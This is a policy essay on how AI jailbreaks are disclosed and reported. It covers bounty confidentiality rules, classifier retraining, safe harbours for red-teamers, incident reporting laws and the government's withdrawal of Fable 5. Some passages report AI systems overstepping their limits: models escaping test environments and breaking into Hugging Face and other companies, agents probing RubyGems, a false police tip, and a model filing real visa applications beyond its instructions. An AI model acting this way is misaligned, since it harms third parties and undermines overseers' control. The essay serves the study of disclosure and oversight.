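Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may tell others that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may never disclose a jailbreak they submit, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

A company has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until it has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they argue that the agreements go further than safety requires and mainly protect the companies' reputations. They also find it unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

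The cyber programme for Fable 5 has no such agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Because biological weapons are at least as dangerous as cyberattacks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's order.

They also say that a researcher who does not join a bounty program has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. That is too strong if a form Anthropic offered in January 2026 was still open. On its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, Anthropic invited anyone to submit universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. The microbiologist could have used the form, but Anthropic did not promise on the page to reply or to give a date for a fix.

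### Repairing something that has no faulty line

An engineer can find and correct the lines in the clinic's software that give patients too much access. A jailbreak exploits what a model learned from an enormous number of examples, so there are no such lines to correct. OpenAI gave this as a reason for excluding safety problems from its first bug bounty in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as writing that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

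The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak, so it needs to know which model version the researcher used and whether they reached it through the developer's website, its programming interface or another firm's product, because each may have different safeguards. The developer then judges how serious the jailbreak is and, if it decides to act, usually retrains a classifier.

Anthropic tested how well such retraining works. It split about 16,000 prompts from a previous red-teaming exercise into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on attacks from the earlier half, and the team trained a classifier on these variations. On the later half, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it into the product could take days.

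The result supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave over Google, which has argued that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. But both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic expects that a fundamentally new kind of attack could take weeks or months to fix.

The repair also raised the share of questions that the classifier wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Fixing the clinic's software would not normally leave innocent patients worse off.

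Researchers and companies can also disagree about when a jailbreak counts as fixed. After Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A researcher who retests a repaired model and gets through once in 200 tries may think the company has failed, while the company considers the problem solved.

The company usually settles such disagreements itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to rate a finding as minor. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from answering reports at all. The essay quotes legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

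### One jailbreak, several companies

If a jailbreak also works on a rival's chatbot, both companies need to know. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary software flaws, asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company. Researchers then have to find the right address and fill in a different form for each company.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and the paper links this confusion to the habit of posting jailbreaks on social media.

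In response, the team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI. A researcher answers a short set of questions, and the tool produces a standard report that software can read. The researcher can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it and handle the rest privately. By August 2026 the tool could pass reports to CERT/CC.

The tool builds on a proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Shayne Longpre of MIT. It called for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and legally protect those who submit them, and shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports through subscriptions. For example, Meta could receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models, and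 a government agency could receive every report tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks year-round and grade them by one published standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the companies to repair their models. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay the finder a bounty from a fund supplied by the companies, and release statistics on how quickly each company repairs its models.

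They also suggest changes that companies could make immediately:

- Confidentiality agreements should let researchers inform governments and other affected companies.
- Companies should publish their scoring guides and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
- Bounties should run all year and cover more kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreaks and defences. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to do this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

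A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for the most capable models, which would make it a target for spies and criminals. Companies may also resist automatic notice to governments. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, but it investigates them first. Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, which gives other developers reason to want the same chance to assess a finding before officials see it.

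### When to publish

Publishing a software flaw helps customers protect themselves, because they have to know about it to install the update. When a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the developer can repair it for everyone at once, without customers installing anything.

Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak is risky because a reader may only need to paste it into a chat window. The wording may still work on a competitor's model after the first company has blocked it. But if a researcher waits to publish until every affected company has fixed its model, the slowest company determines the publication date, and some companies may never act.

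A fixed deadline for publishing everything would therefore be dangerous, but an indefinite ban would keep the public from knowing which companies repair their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential while letting researchers publish a general account after a repair or a reasonable wait. The microbiologist could then publish the product's name, the kind of jailbreak, the date of her report and the number of days until the repair.

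Even a general account of a jailbreak may give a skilled attacker a useful hint. Readers also cannot check the account without the prompt, so the researcher could exaggerate the claim or the company could deny it. An independent body that had reproduced the jailbreak could confirm the account without releasing the prompt. This is the best argument for a clearinghouse, because a better reporting form or a larger bounty would not give readers a way to verify the claim.

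### The legal risk to researchers

To find her jailbreak, the microbiologist had to ask for material that the company's usage policy forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close her account or take her to court. They report that companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can end other research that depends on it. In the team's experience, some people avoided the most sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with friends.

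Two American laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and in some cases the owner can also sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the ban on exceeding access narrowly, so it is less likely to cover someone who uses a valid account in a forbidden way. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A company might argue that its safeguards are a lock on its software, but a jailbreaker already has permission to use the model and changes only its answers.

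In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The policy addresses security flaws, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's harmful answer counts as one. The policy also does not stop a company from suing a researcher.

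Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer a safe harbour with two parts. The legal part is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's disclosure rules. The technical part protects these researchers' accounts from suspension.

In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, which covers software flaws, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy's rules in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides who has done so. The policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme and gives an email address for reporting them, so a person who reports one cannot be sure that the promise applies.

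No company can protect a researcher from every law. In some countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime whatever the reason, so a tester who gets a model to produce one may break the law by saving it as evidence. Of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, only one gave any guidance on this.

### Whether a safe harbour would protect attackers

Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Supporters of a safe harbour reply that protection should depend on what people do, whatever they call themselves. Anthropic's rules for software flaws already work this way. Researchers must report what they find, leave other people's accounts alone, make no threats and go no further than they need to prove a flaw exists. A person who sells the flaw or uses it against someone loses the protection.

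This answer works well for the legal promise, because by the time the company decides whether to sue, it can see whether the person reported the jailbreak or used it. The promise also doesn't stop the police from pursuing someone who has committed a crime.

Protecting researchers' accounts from closure is harder, because a researcher and an attacker may send exactly the same prompts. Companies rely on closing accounts to stop people who keep attempting jailbreaks, and attackers could avoid this if they only had to tick a box marked "research".

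Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Trusted universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or companies could offer a transparent appeal to those they suspend. Advance approval lets the company distinguish researchers' traffic from everyone else's, as Anthropic's separate test access already does, but it tends to favour people with connections. An appeal is also open to unknown researchers, but their accounts stay closed until it is decided. A quick appeal would be enough for most subjects, but companies have a stronger reason to approve researchers first when the subject is biological weapons, because a single answer could do harm before anyone reviews the case.

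## Reporting incidents to authorities

An incident reporting law requires the company that runs a model to tell a public authority when certain kinds of events happen, usually within a fixed time. The authority can then warn others who may be at risk and notice problems that recur at several companies.

In Europe and the United States, the duty to report an incident mostly begins only when it has caused serious harm. A jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone usually does not have to be reported, however dangerous it is. China's rules instead depend on what the model produced, whether or not harm followed.

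### The parts of a reporting rule

Anyone drafting a reporting rule has to settle six things:

- **Trigger.** This is the event that creates the duty. It may be a death, a break-in or merely a close call.
- **Reporter.** This is usually the model's developer, although a hospital or bank may be the first to notice the harm.
- **Deadline.** Much depends on when it starts. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most deadlines start on discovery, so a company can meet a 15-day limit and still leave a victim uninformed for more than two months.
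- **Recipient.** The report has to reach someone who can act on it. After an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.
- **Investigation.** The company may examine its own failure, or an outsider may do so.
- **Publication.** Other developers and the public may learn what went wrong, or the report may stay in a government file.

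The main laws settle these points as follows:

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's interim measures for generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident or malfunction that leads to one of several listed harms | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm | Essentially the same as California's | The provider finds illegal content, or users breaking the law with its service |
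| Reporter | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Large developers of the most advanced models | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | No fixed number of hours or days |
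| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The competent authorities |
| Investigation | The AI Office can demand information and test the model | The state office reviews the report | The state office reviews the report | Authorities can inspect the service |
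| Publication | None routinely | Yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly report by the state office | None required |
| Start | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in January 2027 and has the same 72-hour deadline. The European deadlines in days apply only to initial reports from companies that follow the code. These companies then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

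### What counts as serious

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report such incidents, along with possible corrective measures.

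California's definition is more detailed and in most respects narrower. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have played a particular part in it, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
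- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- The model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers deception by the model, so it does not apply when a user tricks the model.

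### One jailbreak under four laws

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with cyberattacks, and she tells the developer privately. Someone else then posts the same jailbreak on social media. Later, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, where he steals patient records and shuts down the computers. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies.

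| | Private finding | Public post | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No | No, until harm follows | Yes |
| California | No | No | Probably not |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | Probably not |
| China | Yes, if the provider learns that its public service produced illegal content | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |

In Europe, neither the private finding nor the public post has led to any of the four results. The AI Office may still learn of the jailbreak, more slowly, through an updated risk report. Companies that follow the code must update this report when something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, as a universal jailbreak in public circulation could. But each company decides for itself whether this has happened, and the short incident deadlines do not apply.

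After the hospital attack, a company that follows the code would have five days to report the cybersecurity breach and ten to report the death. Its account of the causes would have to cover the inputs the attacker used and how he got around the safeguards. The code therefore requires companies to describe a jailbreak to the authorities only after it has contributed to serious harm.

To report an incident, the developer also has to know that its model was involved. It can look up the criminal's conversation with the chatbot but may never connect it with the break-in at the hospital, whose staff cannot see the conversation. Shorter deadlines would not help, because they start only when the developer learns of its model's part in the incident. For the developer to find out, the police or the hospital would have to pass on evidence from the criminal's computer.

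California's threshold probably excludes even the hospital attack. One patient died, far fewer than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the definition of a catastrophic risk, and a human criminal directed the attack. The attack doesn't fit the other three categories either. The hospital would have its own duties, since all 50 states require organisations to notify people after certain leaks of personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The developer whose model helped the attacker would not have to report under those laws unless its own systems had leaked data.

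In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that defined reportable incidents more broadly than California's law. The definition included critical failures of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. A universal jailbreak of a model that could help build weapons might have qualified even if no one was hurt. Later amendments aligned the definition with California's.

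Under Article 14 of China's measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers users breaking the law with its service must act against them, keep records and report. A jailbreak is therefore reportable once the provider sees that it has produced something illegal, whether or not it has caused harm. The measures do not apply to a model that the public cannot yet use, so they would not cover a finding from testing before release.

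Illegal content in China includes political speech that the government forbids. As written, China's rules create the same reporting duty when a user gets a chatbot to criticise the state as when a user obtains instructions for a weapon. The rules therefore cover harmless jailbreaks and were not designed to single out dangerous ones.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an in-house test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No attacker caused this malfunction, but it is the best available test of the reporting thresholds. If a real break-in at another company does not clearly meet them, a jailbreak that someone has only demonstrated is unlikely to.

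OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable, though future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the question open. The breach killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and whether it did serious harm to property is arguable. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

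There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers read the Act's research exemption as covering testing. If they are right, a model could break into another company before its release without creating a duty to report, although the same break-in a week after release could create one.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the investigations. According to Constantin, who relays that report, both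 companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office had judged insufficient.

OpenAI did not treat every such event as reportable. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

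*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's categories for loss of control and stolen weights both require death or injury. The category for deceptive models comes closest to covering the breach, but escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

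### What Washington demanded on 9 October 2026

The federal government had no general reporting rule when these events came to light. Merken and Scarcella explained in September that older laws required companies to disclose some incidents. A publicly traded company, for example, has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it matters to investors. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no consumer or investor was harmed.

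In early October, Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. Hoefer recounts that the model had instructions to fill in a practice form but used the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

On 9 October, a response came from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that President Trump formed at the end of September. They told AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", cooperate with law enforcement, repair any damage and prevent a repetition. They wrote that this "notification and remediation process is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes their full statement.

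However, the statement does not appear to create a binding legal duty. It cites no statute, does not define an incident and gives no deadline beyond "immediately". Curi and colleagues noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Fischer and Presta found on 30 November that there was still no federal law clearly requiring companies to report breakouts.

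A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who helps lead the task force, vowed to use tools including export controls against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat was credible because the government had used an export control order against Anthropic in June. A duty enforced this way is hard to plan for, because a company can't look up which events it covers or what the penalty is for reporting late.

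The statement does not mention jailbreaks, and it is unclear whether a private finding would count as an "incident". But Michael is responsible for building a reporting system, now under construction, that Stan reports should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. If the reporting system covers jailbreaks that have harmed nobody, it will cover more than the European and state laws do, though without their legal force.

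### A definition that leaves attackers out

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The final ones are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

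The agencies wrote it after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

The guidance therefore concentrates on what it calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes actions directed through prompt injection, an example given in a footnote.

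Suppose an agent that manages a mailbox forwards private messages to a stranger. This can be a control incident if the agent decided on its own that forwarding them would help finish its task, but not if it was following an instruction the stranger hid in an email, even though the mailbox's owner loses the same messages in both cases.

The distinction is useful for prevention because the two failures need different fixes. It is less useful for deciding what to report, because the company may not know at first which failure occurred. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring an initial report as soon as the company sees the harm, and the cause later. Europe's code already separates initial and final reports in this way.

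Attacks may meet at least one federal definition of an incident. The guidance contrasts control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. The forwarded messages would count as a cybersecurity incident because the attacker broke their confidentiality. A jailbreak is harder to classify. The standard federal definition, which the guidance quotes, includes violations of "acceptable use policies", and a jailbreaker usually violates the developer's usage policy. But a reading that literal would also cover every trivial breach of a chatbot's rules.

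### Near misses

In ordinary usage, a near miss is an event that caused no harm but easily could have. The October guidance defines one as an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Because control incidents exclude attacks, a universal jailbreak found by a tester does not qualify. It is clearly a near miss in the ordinary sense, since the safeguards failed and only a malicious user was needed for harm to occur.

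Reports of near misses are useful because serious accidents are rare. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows a single failure. Collecting these reports could also show which safeguards usually catch problems in time.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a paper for the AI conference AAAI, draws on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries. It identifies seven design choices on which such systems differ: their goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident they cover, whether they include near misses or only harm that has already occurred, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

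Whether reporting is mandatory affects which incidents it can cover. A mandatory system needs a clear threshold, because it would be unfair to fine a company for not reporting an incident when the threshold is vague. Drafters can make the threshold clear by tying it to deaths or financial losses, but that leaves out near misses. A voluntary system can accept anything that seems worth knowing, including a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, but it depends on companies' willingness to use it. The two systems can operate together, with mandatory reports of serious harm going to a regulator and voluntary reports of near misses going to an agency that has no power to punish.

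GovAI recommends extending the mandatory regimes to near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Two recent incidents support this. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems episode. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and Fischer and Presta write that it disclosed the incident only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

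A rule that requires companies to report near misses may make the most careful company appear the most dangerous, because companies that monitor their systems less will discover fewer near misses. Lawmakers would also have to require companies to monitor their systems, or at least to keep the records an outsider would need to find near misses.

Regulators would also have to decide which jailbreaks developers should report. UK AISI had found weaknesses in every system it examined up to December 2025, so a report that a model has a universal jailbreak would tell an authority very little. The authority would learn more from how many days the jailbreak worked, how many accounts used it before the developer fixed it, and whether it also worked on other companies' models. Regulators could require developers to report these facts whenever they confirm that a universal jailbreak in an area such as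 biological weapons works on a product already in use.

### Who investigates

Most of these regimes rely on the company that suffered the failure to explain it. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let an outside group investigate. GovAI says such voluntary investigations have identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The EU does not require independent investigations or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

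GovAI proposes mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. After the hospital attack, for example, the company might report a "new type of jailbreak" whether the classifier missed the criminal's requests or flagged them and nobody at the company followed up. An independent investigator could establish which happened.

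Investigators may need records that the developer has already deleted. Anthropic usually deletes its traffic records for its most capable models after 30 days. If a criminal used a jailbreak in July and the police traced it to the model in late September, most of the relevant records could be gone. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Keeping everyone's conversations for longer would make attacks easier to investigate but put more private data at risk. A narrower rule could require companies to keep only the exchanges that a classifier has flagged.

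### Objections

Critics of broad reporting duties worry that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 10 million requests a day and that one in 100,000 is a successful jailbreak. Reporting each one would produce 36,500 reports a year. If each report took an hour to read, the authority would need about 20 full-time staff for that company alone, and they could easily overlook an important report.

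This is a good argument against requiring companies to report every jailbreak, but it doesn't rule out a narrower requirement. A rule could require one report per technique instead of one per conversation, and let companies report less serious cases as a periodic total. Underreporting also looks like a greater danger at present than overreporting, since the authorities learned of several of the summer's incidents late or from someone other than the developer.

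Keeping reports confidential is a harder problem. Someone could use a useful report on an unrepaired jailbreak to attack the model. If the laws covered such jailbreaks, a developer might have to send the report to authorities in Brussels, Washington and three state capitals, and each copy would give spies another target. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, and confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives, but neither protects against a break-in. Companies could reduce the risk by describing the weakness in general terms and leaving out the exact prompts, which officials could examine on the company's premises if they needed them.

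The third worry is that companies will have to supply evidence against themselves. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use all of this. American companies cannot refuse to report on constitutional grounds, because the Supreme Court has held that the right against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals. But a company's lawyers can still keep its reports late, short and vague.

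The usual answer is a safe harbour, which limits the penalties for companies that report promptly and honestly. GovAI suggests piloting one. According to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), White House task force officials held a private meeting in November 2026 where they urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. A month earlier, the task force had threatened companies that failed to report. The recommendation would not stop victims from suing, so it would remove only part of the risk that Hoefer describes.

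American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Anonymity would work less well for AI because there are so few leading developers. For example, readers of an anonymous report about models escaping a test and breaking into Hugging Face would know whose models they were.

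A safe harbour would be too generous if filing a report removed all liability, because a developer could then neglect its safeguards and escape liability by reporting the consequences. A narrower version would stop regulators from using the report as evidence but let them use the company's existing logs and emails. It could also exclude companies that conceal part of what happened or fail to make the repair they promised.

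## Government orders to withdraw a model: the Fable 5 case

The most drastic response to a jailbreak is to withdraw the model. The US government did this for the first time in June 2026, over a jailbreak that is not known to have harmed anyone. Congress had not passed a law for this purpose, so officials used export controls, which restrict foreign access to weapons and sensitive technology.

### From release to shutdown

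Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and that nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

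Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. Herrera and Nolan also relay a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

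Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

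At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat", according to Axios' company source. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could make either model available outside the United States or to any foreign person inside the country. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut both models off for everyone.

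### How a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It can also tell a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence, which is much quicker than issuing a new regulation. Commerce has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law website Just Security.

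Export law can also apply inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to a French colleague there, the law can treat this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to Fable 5, so it covered French users in both Paris and Texas, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic knew little about most of its users, whereas an engineering company can check its employees' passports. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for a cloud service with little more than an email address. The provider does not ask their nationality, and although it can see roughly where they are connecting from, they can easily disguise their location. An American could also use the model and forward the answers to anyone.

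Business customers made compliance even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law-firm briefing, warns that a deemed export could occur through a company's internal tools. For example, if a hospital in Ohio used scheduling software that sent questions to Fable 5, someone would have to know the nationality of every employee who used the software, including those who didn't know it used Fable 5.

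The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build such checks. It withdrew the two new models from Americans as well and kept its older models running.

Commerce later took a more workable approach, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the wording, which lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could follow that rule because it only had to recognise its approved customers. The same approach would be of little use for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

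### Whether using a chatbot counts as an export

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found that the order departed from Commerce's earlier position. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

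According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner, and a person who chats with Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights. Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had restricted particular kinds of answers, which users do receive, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

The government could reply that a model that explains how to exploit a flaw teaches its user much as an engineer would. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law but a weaker one for reading the existing law this way. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which left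 these questions open.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic gave its side on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The administration's side comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) covers Sacks's post on X. CNAS quotes the administration calling its source a "highly credible trusted partner".

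| | Anthropic's account | The administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak did | It got the model to find a few minor, already known flaws in one body of code, which other public models could also find | It opened a way to the cyber abilities of Mythos, which Sacks likened to a cyberweapon |
| The evidence | The government gave only verbal evidence, and its letter contained no details | A trusted partner reported the jailbreak, and the NSA reviewed the findings |
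| The government's request | Take down both models within 90 minutes | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model |
| Anthropic's response | It never refused to fix anything, according to a source close to the company | Amodei called the jailbreak not serious and refused to do either |

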